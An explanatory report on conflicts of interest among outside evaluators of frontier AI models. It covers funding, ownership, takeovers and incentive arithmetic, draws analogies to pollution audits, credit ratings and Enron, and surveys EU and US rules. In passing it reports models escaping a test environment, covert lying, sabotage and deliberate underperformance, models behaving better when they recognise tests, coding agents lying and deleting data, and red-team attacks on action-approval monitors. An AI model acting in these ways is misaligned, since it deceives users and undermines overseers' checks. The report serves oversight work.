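Irregular and OpenAI already share an investor, Sequoia Capital, which led Irregular's $80 million funding round in 2025. In September 2026 Globes reported that Irregular was raising more money at a $1.5 billion valuation, in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. The round was not yet final, and Irregular does not appear to have announced its completion since. Thrive had earlier bought shares from OpenAI's employees in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*.

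If the round closes on those terms, Thrive will join Sequoia in owning part of both Irregular and OpenAI, whose models Irregular evaluates. At those valuations, an investor that owned the same percentage of each company would lose as much from a 0.3% fall in OpenAI's value as from Irregular becoming worthless. Such an investor has little financial reason to want a report that delays an OpenAI release. There is no public evidence that either firm has tried to influence Irregular's findings, and investors may never see them before publication.

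Developers sometimes invest in evaluators. Anthropic put $1 million into Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The investment is small for a company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so it probably gives Anthropic little formal power. Still, Anthropic is OpenAI's main rival, and it partly owns an evaluator that now works inside OpenAI.

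Individual evaluators can also have a stake, because many experts on frontier AI hold shares in developers, often because they used to work for one. They can't easily sell shares in a private company, and may have to wait until it arranges a sale like OpenAI's. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market in November, which would make it easier for its former staff to sell.

Brundage and colleagues think that excluding everyone who holds shares in the company under audit could leave too few qualified people. They would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it wants its embedded evaluators to have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture may be large enough to avoid such dependence even though Anthropic pays it, but Faculty, the Accenture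 unit that does the work, may not be.

### Free tokens and access

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid developers' money. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and AISI. In the six months to August 2026 it secured about $71 million in commitments, according to METR's *Updates*. An evaluator can therefore raise a substantial budget without charging developers, although less well-known organisations may find it harder.

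METR refuses fees but acknowledges that it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies. If developers stopped supplying them, METR could probably afford some computing time on public models, but it couldn't buy the deeper access that requires a developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften or withhold findings to protect this kind of access, and refusing fees doesn't remove that pressure.

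METR has nonetheless published findings that developers might not have wanted. In March 2026 it reported flaws in Anthropic's internal monitoring. In November it said that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" how fast the company's progress was accelerating, according to Scripps News. Anthropic gave METR more access between those two reports, which is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic and keep working with it. The public record can't show whether METR ever avoided a question for fear of losing access, because that would leave no public trace.

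Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some of these ties are public. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, for which Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's donors also include people from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic.

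These links justify asking for disclosure, but they are a weaker source of bias than a contract. A grant that METR's parent organisation received four years ago does not depend on what METR reports now. The links would matter more if METR's findings about Anthropic were consistently milder than its findings about other developers, but nobody has published that comparison.

### Job moves and takeovers

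The field is small enough that people often move between developers and evaluators. Nick Cammarata, for example, once worked at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Former employees who become evaluators know where a developer keeps its records and which explanations to doubt, but they may be reluctant to embarrass old colleagues.

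Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, worry that evaluators may later take jobs at companies they have assessed, as some regulators do. Unlike a fee, a hoped-for job is not in any contract, and an evaluation organisation that limits its income from one client cannot control whether its staff hope to work there.

The prospect of a takeover can be worth far more than either. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating security breaches by its own models, its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire (The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*). One executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. IT之家 reports that the companies did not reach a deal because Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more by staying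 independent and selling to several developers. On 16 November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four embedded evaluators.

Goodfire's decision shows that it doesn't want a sale at any price. But its owners know that OpenAI was interested and could come back. Goodfire also plans to sell to several developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with all of them. Mowshowitz tells readers to draw their own conclusions about its motives.

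OpenAI bought Promptfoo, whose open-source software companies use to test AI applications for weaknesses. The software also works with competitors' models, so a company that uses it to compare OpenAI with other suppliers now relies on a product that OpenAI owns. Because the code is open, users can at least inspect how the tests work. Founders of other testing companies can also see from the purchase that a developer may buy them out.

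### What an adverse report can cost

A simple calculation shows how much the payment arrangement matters. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year and decides each year whether to hire it again. The evaluator has a 90% chance of another year's work after a favourable report and a 60% chance after an adverse one. If it loses the work it never gets it back, and if it keeps the work its later reports are all favourable. One adverse report then reduces its expected income over the next five years by

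(p − q) × F × (1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴),

where p is the chance of rehiring after a favourable report (0.9), q is the chance after an adverse one (0.6) and F is the annual fee. The result is 0.3 × $1 million × 4.10, or about $1.23 million, which is more than a full year's fee.

If the evaluator has a five-year contract that the developer can't end early, and renewal depends only on the last report, an adverse report in any of the first four years costs the evaluator nothing. In the fifth year, it puts a whole new contract at risk and costs 0.3 × $5 million, or $1.5 million. A ban on renewal would remove that loss too.

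Finally, suppose five developers each pay $1 million a year into a common fund, which assigns five evaluators to them at random every year. Each evaluator earns $1 million a year whatever it reports. The risk of bias returns if developers can influence the fund. If an adverse report adds five percentage points to the chance that the fund drops the evaluator for five years, the evaluator's expected loss is $250,000.

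| Arrangement | Expected income lost through one adverse report |
|---|---|
| Developer chooses each year | $1.23 million |
| Five-year contract, renewable | Nothing in years one to four; $1.5 million in year five |
| Five-year contract, not renewable | Nothing |
| Common fund, random assignment | Nothing |
| Common fund that developers can influence | $250,000 |

The probabilities are invented, and developers do not publish how often they rehire evaluators that criticise them. A developer that wanted honest advice might prefer an evaluator that had found a serious problem. Evaluators also have reputations to protect, but confidential reports make it less likely that anyone would discover they had softened their findings. If the chance of discovery were only 10%, an evaluator would make more money by reporting honestly only if discovery would cost it more than $12 million.

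None of the payment arrangements in the table addresses a possible takeover. A sale of Goodfire at $5 billion would bring its owners $3.75 billion more than its February valuation. If a harsh report lowered the chance of that sale by one percentage point, the owners would lose $37.5 million in expected value, about 30 times the loss under annual rehiring.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years. Many plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

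The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group continued to hire their own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then revisited some of the plants, without warning the auditors, and repeated their measurements. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

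Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the heaviest polluters.

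The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the researchers couldn't tell how much each contributed. A common fund for AI evaluation that paid evaluators but never checked their work might achieve much less than the experiment did.

The basic conflict is the same in AI. Reuters reports that experts have complained about developers choosing their own evaluators, and developers know much more about their products than the public does. Some AI tests would be easy to repeat, because a second evaluator could run the same tasks on the same saved version of a model and compare the scores.

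But AI evaluators differ from Gujarat's auditors in ways that could reduce bias or make it harder to detect. METR and Apollo depend on their reputations to attract donors, staff and clients, whereas the auditors did routine work for a regulator and had little public reputation. However, the result of a model evaluation depends on many reasonable choices, while a smokestack reading is either right or wrong. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how it counted cheating. An evaluator could therefore please a client without inventing a number, by choosing the milder method, giving the model a smaller token budget or agreeing to a narrower test. A second team that repeated the same test would get the same mild result, so repeat checks would also need to cover the choice of method.

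Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could punish them for high readings. This gave them a strong reason to want false reports, but also a reason to cut pollution once the reports became accurate. Where an AI developer makes its own release decision, a more accurate report may not lead to the same change in behaviour.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies are closer to AI evaluators in that their results rest on expert judgement. Until 1970 the main American agencies charged investors for ratings. Moody's then began charging bond issuers instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while it alone charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.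 The increase was largest for issuers likely to pay the most in fees.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs, the complex debt securities that did much of the damage in the 2008 financial crisis. A leading rating agency had often given its top rating to a larger share of a security than its own model supported. The securities with the largest adjustments later had the most severe downgrades, which suggests that the agency wasn't adjusting for real information the model had left out.

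Neither study randomly assigned who paid, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment that payment caused the bias. But they are more worrying for AI in one respect, because the agencies were famous and published their ratings, and their reputations still didn't prevent the problem.

### Has anyone measured bias among AI evaluators?

No published study appears to have measured whether payment, ownership or access biases the evaluators of frontier models. Evidence from pollution audits and credit ratings makes such bias likely enough to guard against, but it can't show how large the bias is or which evaluators have it.

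Individual cases don't settle whether funding or ownership biases evaluators' findings. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, so evaluators do sometimes deliver bad news. Irregular took a milder view of the escapes from its test environment than its customer, Anthropic, eventually did. This could be because Irregular wanted to keep its clients happy, or because it didn't have the results of the later experiments that led Anthropic to change its own mind.

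A proper study of funding bias would have evaluators with different funding test the same version of a model with the same access, and compare their findings. This would be difficult because there are few evaluators and they specialise in different risks. Comparing Irregular's cyber results with SecureBio's biology results, for instance, would not show whether funding affected either. Many findings also stay confidential, perhaps including the most revealing ones.

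### Remedies and what they cost

Pooled funding is the most direct answer to the problem of developers paying their own evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. In July 2025, when they made the proposal, this would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, move them to another company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

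At that rate, even the largest contributor would pay a quarter of what Anthropic expects to spend each year on its work with Accenture, so the pool might need to be larger. Developers as a group could also prefer lenient evaluators, which is a bigger problem. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, but the Forum's members are the companies being evaluated. Putting representatives of the public on the fund's board would help, provided they had real power over which evaluators it hired.

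Brundage and colleagues also consider regulator-run funding pools, industry-wide levies run by an industry body or an independent organisation, and payment by insurers. An insurer that covers a developer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it should want an accurate report. This incentive is strongest for losses the insurer would actually have to pay, and much weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. Government money removes the developer's hold over the evaluator, but ministers may want good news about a national industry. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence about how well any of these alternatives work, and recommend further research without endorsing one.

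Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it would also force them to open their systems to people they didn't choose, sometimes just before a release. A new evaluator would need time to learn how those systems work. Only specialists in the relevant risk could be assigned, and there might be just two or three of them. Such a change also meets political resistance. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to some new securities, but the final law required a study first, and regulators never introduced the system.

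Limits on income from one client are simpler to enforce. Other professions typically treat a client as a concern once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator funded only by equal payments from developers would need at least ten of them to stay within a 10% limit, or seven to stay within 15%. There are hardly that many frontier developers, so the evaluator would have to find donations or sell something else, which might create a new conflict of interest.

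Such a limit can also miss the problem in a large firm. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit services. This was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was an enormous client for the Houston office that handled it. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so $200 million from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of its revenue, but could be vital to the unit that evaluates Anthropic's models. A better limit would apply to the team and the managers whose pay depends on the client.

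Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers judge the conflict for themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, says in *support us* that it gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies, and that it created its mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's involvement until around the time OpenAI announced a record score on that benchmark. Some of the mathematicians had written questions for it without knowing who was paying. Evaluators therefore need to disclose their funding before results are announced. They should also disclose gifts in kind, such as the value of METR's free tokens.

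A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a developer and its evaluator. Its main drawback is the loss of scarce experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. A two-year ban on anyone who had recently worked for a developer would exclude some of the people best able to understand its systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties. This keeps their expertise, but a lead auditor who can't check their work may end up signing their conclusions instead of reaching independent ones.

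Without waiting for a new payment system, funders could pay a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of tests and review the first evaluator's choice of methods, much as the technicians did in Gujarat. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available and give the second evaluator access to it. If the first evaluator's results were repeatedly more favourable to the developer than the second's, the difference would provide the first real measurement of bias in the field.

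## Does it help or harm when one firm both evaluates models and sells defences?

An evaluator that also sells defences has a financial interest in its findings beyond the evaluation fee. Alarming results can help it sell its defences, and reassuring results can please a developer that buys its other services. But one firm may also do both jobs better than two separate firms would.

### The case for combining the services

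Evaluation and defence need the same scarce experts. Someone who can tell whether a model's attack would work against a real company can often tell the company how to stop it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on independent checking of AI companies, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. If evaluators had to give up defensive work, some of their staff would probably leave for better-paid work on security products.

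The two services can also share simulated networks. An evaluator can build a realistic imitation of a company's systems to test whether a model can break in, then reuse it to test whether a monitor detects the attack. The firm Irregular uses a single research platform to test both how well models attack and how well they resist attack. Google DeepMind's researchers have also used the platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks.

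Evaluators see a model's new abilities early. If the model finds a new way to avoid detection, its evaluator can start on a countermeasure before customers encounter the problem. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. That is little time to build a defence, but it is still a head start over security companies that first see the model on release day.

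Finally, products can pay for research. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes a plan to work out how to spend $10 million to $100 million on extremely good monitors for coding agents. Few charities could fund that, but companies that run thousands of agents might. When Apollo Research announced its change of legal form, it said venture investors had funded its initial product work and philanthropy would still support some of its research. Donations can also pay for research without a product, as they do at METR.

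### Has an evaluation led to a better defence?

In the best-documented case, Apollo and OpenAI built 26 tests for covert actions such as lying, sabotage and deliberate underperformance, then trained two OpenAI models to recall and apply rules against them. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents the training as an early method for reducing scheming.

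This looks like a large improvement, and the people who had learned to detect the fault helped to reduce it. But the models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models getting better at recognising tests, which would not improve their behaviour in ordinary use.

Apollo Research has since attacked two systems that approve or block a coding agent's next action, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review. Apollo says it is working with OpenAI to fix the vulnerabilities it found in September 2026.

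None of this required Apollo to sell anything. The AI Security Institute and CAISI sell no products, but their attacks still led OpenAI and Anthropic to repair safeguards in 2025. A tester must be able to talk to the people who build the defence, but can do so without profiting from it.

Combining evaluation with selling defences more plausibly deserves credit for a product's quality when the firm's research goes directly into it. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, the default settings of Watcher, the company's monitoring tool, draw on its study of tens of thousands of records of coding agents at work and more than 40 ways they fail. Apollo's *Announcing Watcher Live* claims that the tool catches 93% of high-severity failures. The company's research may well have raised that figure, but measuring by how much would require a comparison with a monitor built without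 that research.

### How the combination can distort findings

A firm has a self-review conflict when it judges work it helped to produce. Irregular is exposed to this conflict because it helps train the leading developers' models. In his interview with Globes, Omer Nevo did not name the models or say whether the people who help train them also test them.

If Irregular helped train a model to stay within its authorised scope and then tested whether it did, a bad result would reflect poorly on Irregular's own work, so its staff might be slower to believe it. Even impartial staff could get a misleading result if the training and the test used similar simulated networks, because the model might have learned to behave well only in Irregular's environments. A second difficulty is that many defensive skills are also useful for attack, so a firm that improves a model's ability to find flaws may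 later have to judge whether the model is too good at finding them.

Accenture evaluates Anthropic and also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's tools. If it published a finding that made those tools look unsafe, its clients might delay their purchases, and Accenture could lose business even if Anthropic accepted the criticism.

A firm that sells protection can also gain by exaggerating the danger. In a crude case from consumer software, the retailer Office Depot and its supplier Support.com paid $35 million in 2019 to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission alleged that the companies sold repairs using a free scan that reported signs of malware whenever the customer had first answered yes to any of four questions, regardless of what was on the computer.

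No comparable case involving an evaluator of frontier models appears to be public, but the motive exists at any firm that both measures how agents misbehave and sells monitors for them. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) told potential customers at the launch of its monitor, Watcher, that coding agents were "strategically lying to their users" and deleting data. Developers' own incidents have since made such warnings easy to believe. A buyer would still need to know how often such behaviour occurs, and would do better to get that number from someone who doesn't sell monitors.

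The fourth danger is that a firm could use confidential findings for commercial advantage. Apollo's Watcher does much the same job as auto mode and Codex auto-review, and works with the same two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Apollo has therefore studied the weaknesses of two products that compete with its own. It could use what it learned to improve Watcher or to tell customers why they need it. There is no sign that Apollo has misused its findings, and it has published lessons from both exercises, so other companies can learn from them.

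Developers worry more about leaks to their rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that measures under discussion include having employees watch embedded evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second would protect secrets but make it harder for one team to compare two developers. Neither would stop an evaluator from putting what it learned into its own product.

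### When the motives conflict

An evaluator can have reasons both to soften a finding and to exaggerate it. Suppose that it sells a developer a $1 million evaluation and $5 million of defensive work each year, and that an adverse report lowers its chance of keeping both contracts by 30 percentage points. Suppose also that it earns S a year from selling a monitor to other companies, and that publicity from the report raises this income by 5%. Over the next year, the adverse report changes its expected income by

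0.05 × S − 0.3 × ($1 million + $5 million).

The firm earns the same from either report when S is $36 million. It earns more from a mild report when S is lower and more from an alarming one when S is higher. The figures are invented, but they show that an outsider needs to know who buys a firm's products to tell which report would earn it more.

Even at $36 million, the two motives would not guarantee an accurate report. The firm could satisfy both by judging its customer's model leniently and issuing dire warnings about AI agents in general, or about models from a developer that isn't a customer, which would leave readers worried about the wrong models.

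Readers can rarely tell from a finding alone what motivated it. Apollo declined to treat its mild results for GPT-6 Astra as reassuring. That caution might suit a company that sells monitors, but Apollo also gave good reasons for it, and readers can judge those reasons without knowing whether Apollo had a commercial motive too.

### What the firms disclose

The companies that combine these roles have published very different amounts about how they keep them apart.

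| Firm | What it evaluates | What else it builds or sells | Published separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Scheming; developers' monitors | Watcher | Separate product arm; conflict-of-interest rules; an independent director |
| Irregular | Models' cyber abilities and resistance to attack | Defences; help with training models | None apparent |
| Goodfire | OpenAI's training runs | The platform it uses for that assessment | None apparent |
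| Accenture | Anthropic's safety | Help for businesses adopting Anthropic's tools | None in the press releases that announced the evaluation |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own models | Security tools built on those models | Outside testers check some results |

Apollo Research has published the most about how it handles conflicts of interest. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on what Apollo finds, as well as investments and miscellaneous grants from organisations it evaluates. It also requires staff with a financial interest in such an organisation to recuse themselves. Apollo wrote these rules three months before it launched Watcher, and they don't cover product sales, so it could sell a very large Watcher subscription to a developer it evaluates without breaking them. In January 2026 Apollo said that it would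 first seek product customers among companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, which could include the developers it evaluates. There is no public evidence that any of those developers provides much of Watcher's income.

Apollo also reserves a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations. The first person to hold the seat is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, so he is unlikely to overlook that imbalance. But the other two directors could presumably outvote him.

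Goodfire says it will use its platform to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment" at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If Goodfire reports that a training run went well, it may be judging its own repairs as well as showing what its product can do. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI and the four assessors call such work "collaborations". Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is reasonable in Goodfire's case. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* confirms that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It may help them greatly, but it is a weak basis for telling the public that an independent assessor has checked the model.

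OpenAI and Anthropic have the same conflict on a larger scale, since each rates its own models and sells security tools built on them. Rating GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity delayed its release, but also gave security teams a strong reason to apply for access, because the rating meant that the model was better at finding flaws than any earlier OpenAI model. These incentives partly offset each other, and the published test results support the rating.

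With Anthropic's tools, one model can both find a flaw and rate its severity. In Garrity's comparison, Claude rated far more flaws high or critical than the software's maintainers did. Poor judgement of severity or excess caution on Claude's part is a likelier explanation than commercial interest, although high ratings do make the product look more valuable. Anthropic published the data that showed this difference.

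### What auditing did after Enron

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 drew attention to how much its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned from it for non-audit work. The following year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and Section 201 bars accounting firms from selling certain services to listed companies while auditing them. Most of these services would have the auditor check its own work or act as part of the client's management, and several have close equivalents in AI evaluation.

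| Forbidden to the company's auditor | Nearest equivalent for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Producing the developer's own test results |
| Designing financial information systems | Building the monitors or safeguards under test |
| Valuation and actuarial services | Estimating a risk that it must later review |
| Outsourced internal audit | Running the developer's routine checks on training |
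| Management functions and human resources | Helping to decide how to train a model |

The section also forbids investment services, legal services and expert work unrelated to the audit, and lets the auditors' regulator add to the list. An auditor may still sell tax advice and most other services if the client's audit committee approves in advance. It may also sell the forbidden services to companies it doesn't audit.

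Under a similar rule, Irregular could help train one developer's models and evaluate another's, and Apollo could sell Watcher to a bank. Goodfire's work for OpenAI would probably count as outsourced internal audit, so another firm would have to provide the independent assessment.

Research on whether audits get worse when auditors sell other services to the companies they audit has produced mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies buying more of these services from their auditors showed more signs of adjusting their profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, found that much of this link disappeared when they measured the adjustments differently and accounted for the companies' performance.

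In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested more directly whether auditors are willing to displease a client. An auditor that doubts whether a company will survive must say so in its report, which the company usually hates. Among financially distressed companies, those that paid their auditors more for other services were no less likely to receive this warning.

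*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. It found no consistent link between corrections and the fees auditors received for designing financial systems or for internal audit, both of which section 201 forbids. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because what the auditors learned from the tax work improved the audit. That explanation would support combining services. Companies that bought some other, unspecified services had more corrections.

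These studies make it unlikely that other services routinely corrupt audits, but they can't rule out serious harm in a few cases like Enron. Companies also chose which services to buy, so the comparisons may reflect differences between the companies. Investors may lose confidence even if the audits are sound. *Disclosure of Fees Paid to Auditors and the Market Valuation of Earnings Surprises* (Francis and Ke, 2006) found that after fees became public, share prices responded less to earnings news from companies that paid their auditors a lot for other work. Such a loss of confidence matters even where the evaluator is honest, because an evaluation that nobody believes is of little use to the public.

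AI evaluation differs from auditing in several ways, most of which make the AI case more worrying. Auditors work to detailed common standards, while evaluators make many more choices of their own. A listed company must have an audit, so it can't avoid an unwelcome auditor by going without. Auditors can face lawsuits from investors who relied on their reports. Researchers can count corrected accounts to see which audits failed, but no such record exists for evaluations. An ability that an evaluation misses may be discovered only when someone misuses it, if at all. Auditors also had little to gain from reporting problems at a sound company, so the research on auditing offers almost no evidence about exaggeration.

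Banning firms from doing both would, in one respect, do more harm in AI than in accounting. Most large companies can choose among several big accounting firms, but only two or three organisations may be able to test for a particular AI risk. Excluding one because it also sells defences could leave nobody qualified to do the testing.

### Why penetration testing is different

Penetration testers attack a company's systems with its permission, and their firm often helps to repair the flaws they find. Few people object to this. The customer owns the system and would suffer from a break-in, so it has good reason to want the truth. It can ask to see an attack work before paying for the repair, which limits exaggeration. Afterwards it can have the attack repeated to check that the repair holds.

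This arrangement works less well when other people rely on the result. The payment-card industry's security standard, for example, requires penetration testers to be organisationally independent of the people who run the system, because banks and cardholders also depend on its security. If an AI model caused a disaster, its developer would suffer, but most of the harm would fall on others.

A sensible way to decide whether a firm can check its own repairs is therefore to ask who will rely on the finding. When Apollo finds a hole in OpenAI's monitor and helps close it, OpenAI is the customer and can check the work. If OpenAI then wants to assure the public that the monitor is sound, someone who didn't help repair it should do the checking. Apollo's current assessment at OpenAI could raise this problem, because it covers whether the company's safeguards would detect a model working covertly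 against the company. Whether Apollo would be reviewing its own repairs depends on how much the assessment relies on Codex auto-review.

### Which safeguards would help?

Separate teams are most useful for protecting secrets. If Apollo's product staff never see confidential findings, they can't use them in Watcher. Apollo already promises to limit sensitive information to as few people as is practical. But its monitoring team has a research half and a product half that are supposed to learn from each other, so the firm would have to specify which lessons they may share. Separation does less to reduce financial conflicts of interest, since both teams' results affect the same owners.

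The most direct answer to self-review is to ban firms from evaluating their own work. Irregular could publish a list of the models it has helped to train and let others evaluate the behaviour it helped to train. The ban would also have to cover later models trained with the same data or methods, so it might eventually apply to most of the leading developers' models. Irregular could still test abilities that its training work had not affected, and could keep its training environments separate from its tests.

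This safeguard loses some expertise, because people who helped build a defence often know best where it is weak. They could tell the new evaluator what they suspect without having any say in its conclusions.

Disclosing all contracts takes little effort, and some evaluators already disclose a good deal. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. According to Tom's Guide, it also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of its unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. METR sells no defences, so banning evaluators from selling them would not remove influences like these.

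In September 2026 OpenAI said that both developers and assessors should disclose conflicts, according to Reuters. A firm that sells several services would make its disclosure useful by giving the value of each contract, including any product sales to the developer it is evaluating. Readers of an Accenture report on Anthropic could then compare what Accenture earned from the evaluation with what it earned from the two companies' joint business.

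Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Professional evaluators may behave better than participants in a short experiment, but a disclosed conflict still needs some other check.

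A second evaluator can check the first one's findings. Exaggeration is fairly easy to catch, because a claimed attack either works or fails when someone else tries it. Anthropic's outside security firms, for example, lowered many of Claude's severity ratings. Understatement is harder to catch, because if the first evaluator reports that a model can't do something, there is no attack to repeat. The second must then try to bring out the ability with its own methods and a large enough budget. It must also have no defensive contract with the same developer, or it may have the same reasons to be lenient.

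## What do laws and standards require of outside evaluators?

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union required developers to have an outsider test every frontier model before release. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary code that developers can sign. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly outside audit of developers' procedures, but the auditor will not have to test any models. California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

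| Rule | Who must be assessed | By whom | From when | What counts as independent | What is published | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer itself; the European Commission may send its own experts | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | No rule for the developer's own tests | No general duty to publish test results | European Commission |
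| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | From signing | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | Summaries, where needed to limit the risk | European Commission, through the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | An outside auditor | 1 January 2028 | No financial interest in either direction; pay not tied to the result | A summary and a redacted report | State attorney general |
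| California SB 813 | Nobody | Auditors that the state has approved, if a developer wants one | Approval rules due by 1 January 2028 | No operational or management dependence; pay not tied to the result | The approval criteria | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No compromising interests and no auditing of one's own work | A register of auditors | The same agency, which can refer cases to the attorney general |
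| New York RAISE Act | No outside assessment required | – | 1 January 2027 | – | The developer's safety framework | State attorney general |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed | An external auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026 | The pledge uses the word "independent" | No duty reported | Nobody |

An audit of procedures and a test of the model can reach opposite results. Suppose a developer's published policy requires 20 cyber tests and two signatures before a release. An auditor who finds the test records and both signatures can report that the developer complied. But the model might still be dangerous if the tests gave it too small a budget to show what it could do. A capability evaluation could reveal that danger, but not whether the developer had followed its policy.

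### The European Union

The EU's AI Act leaves most of the testing to developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including through red teaming, and reduce the risks it finds, but it can do the testing with its own staff. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes that some people read the Act and its Code of Practice together as implying a need for independent auditors, though that reading is a stretch for general-purpose models.

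The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to testing the models themselves. They must give these evaluators enough access, information and time, but the Code describes what counts as enough only in broad terms.

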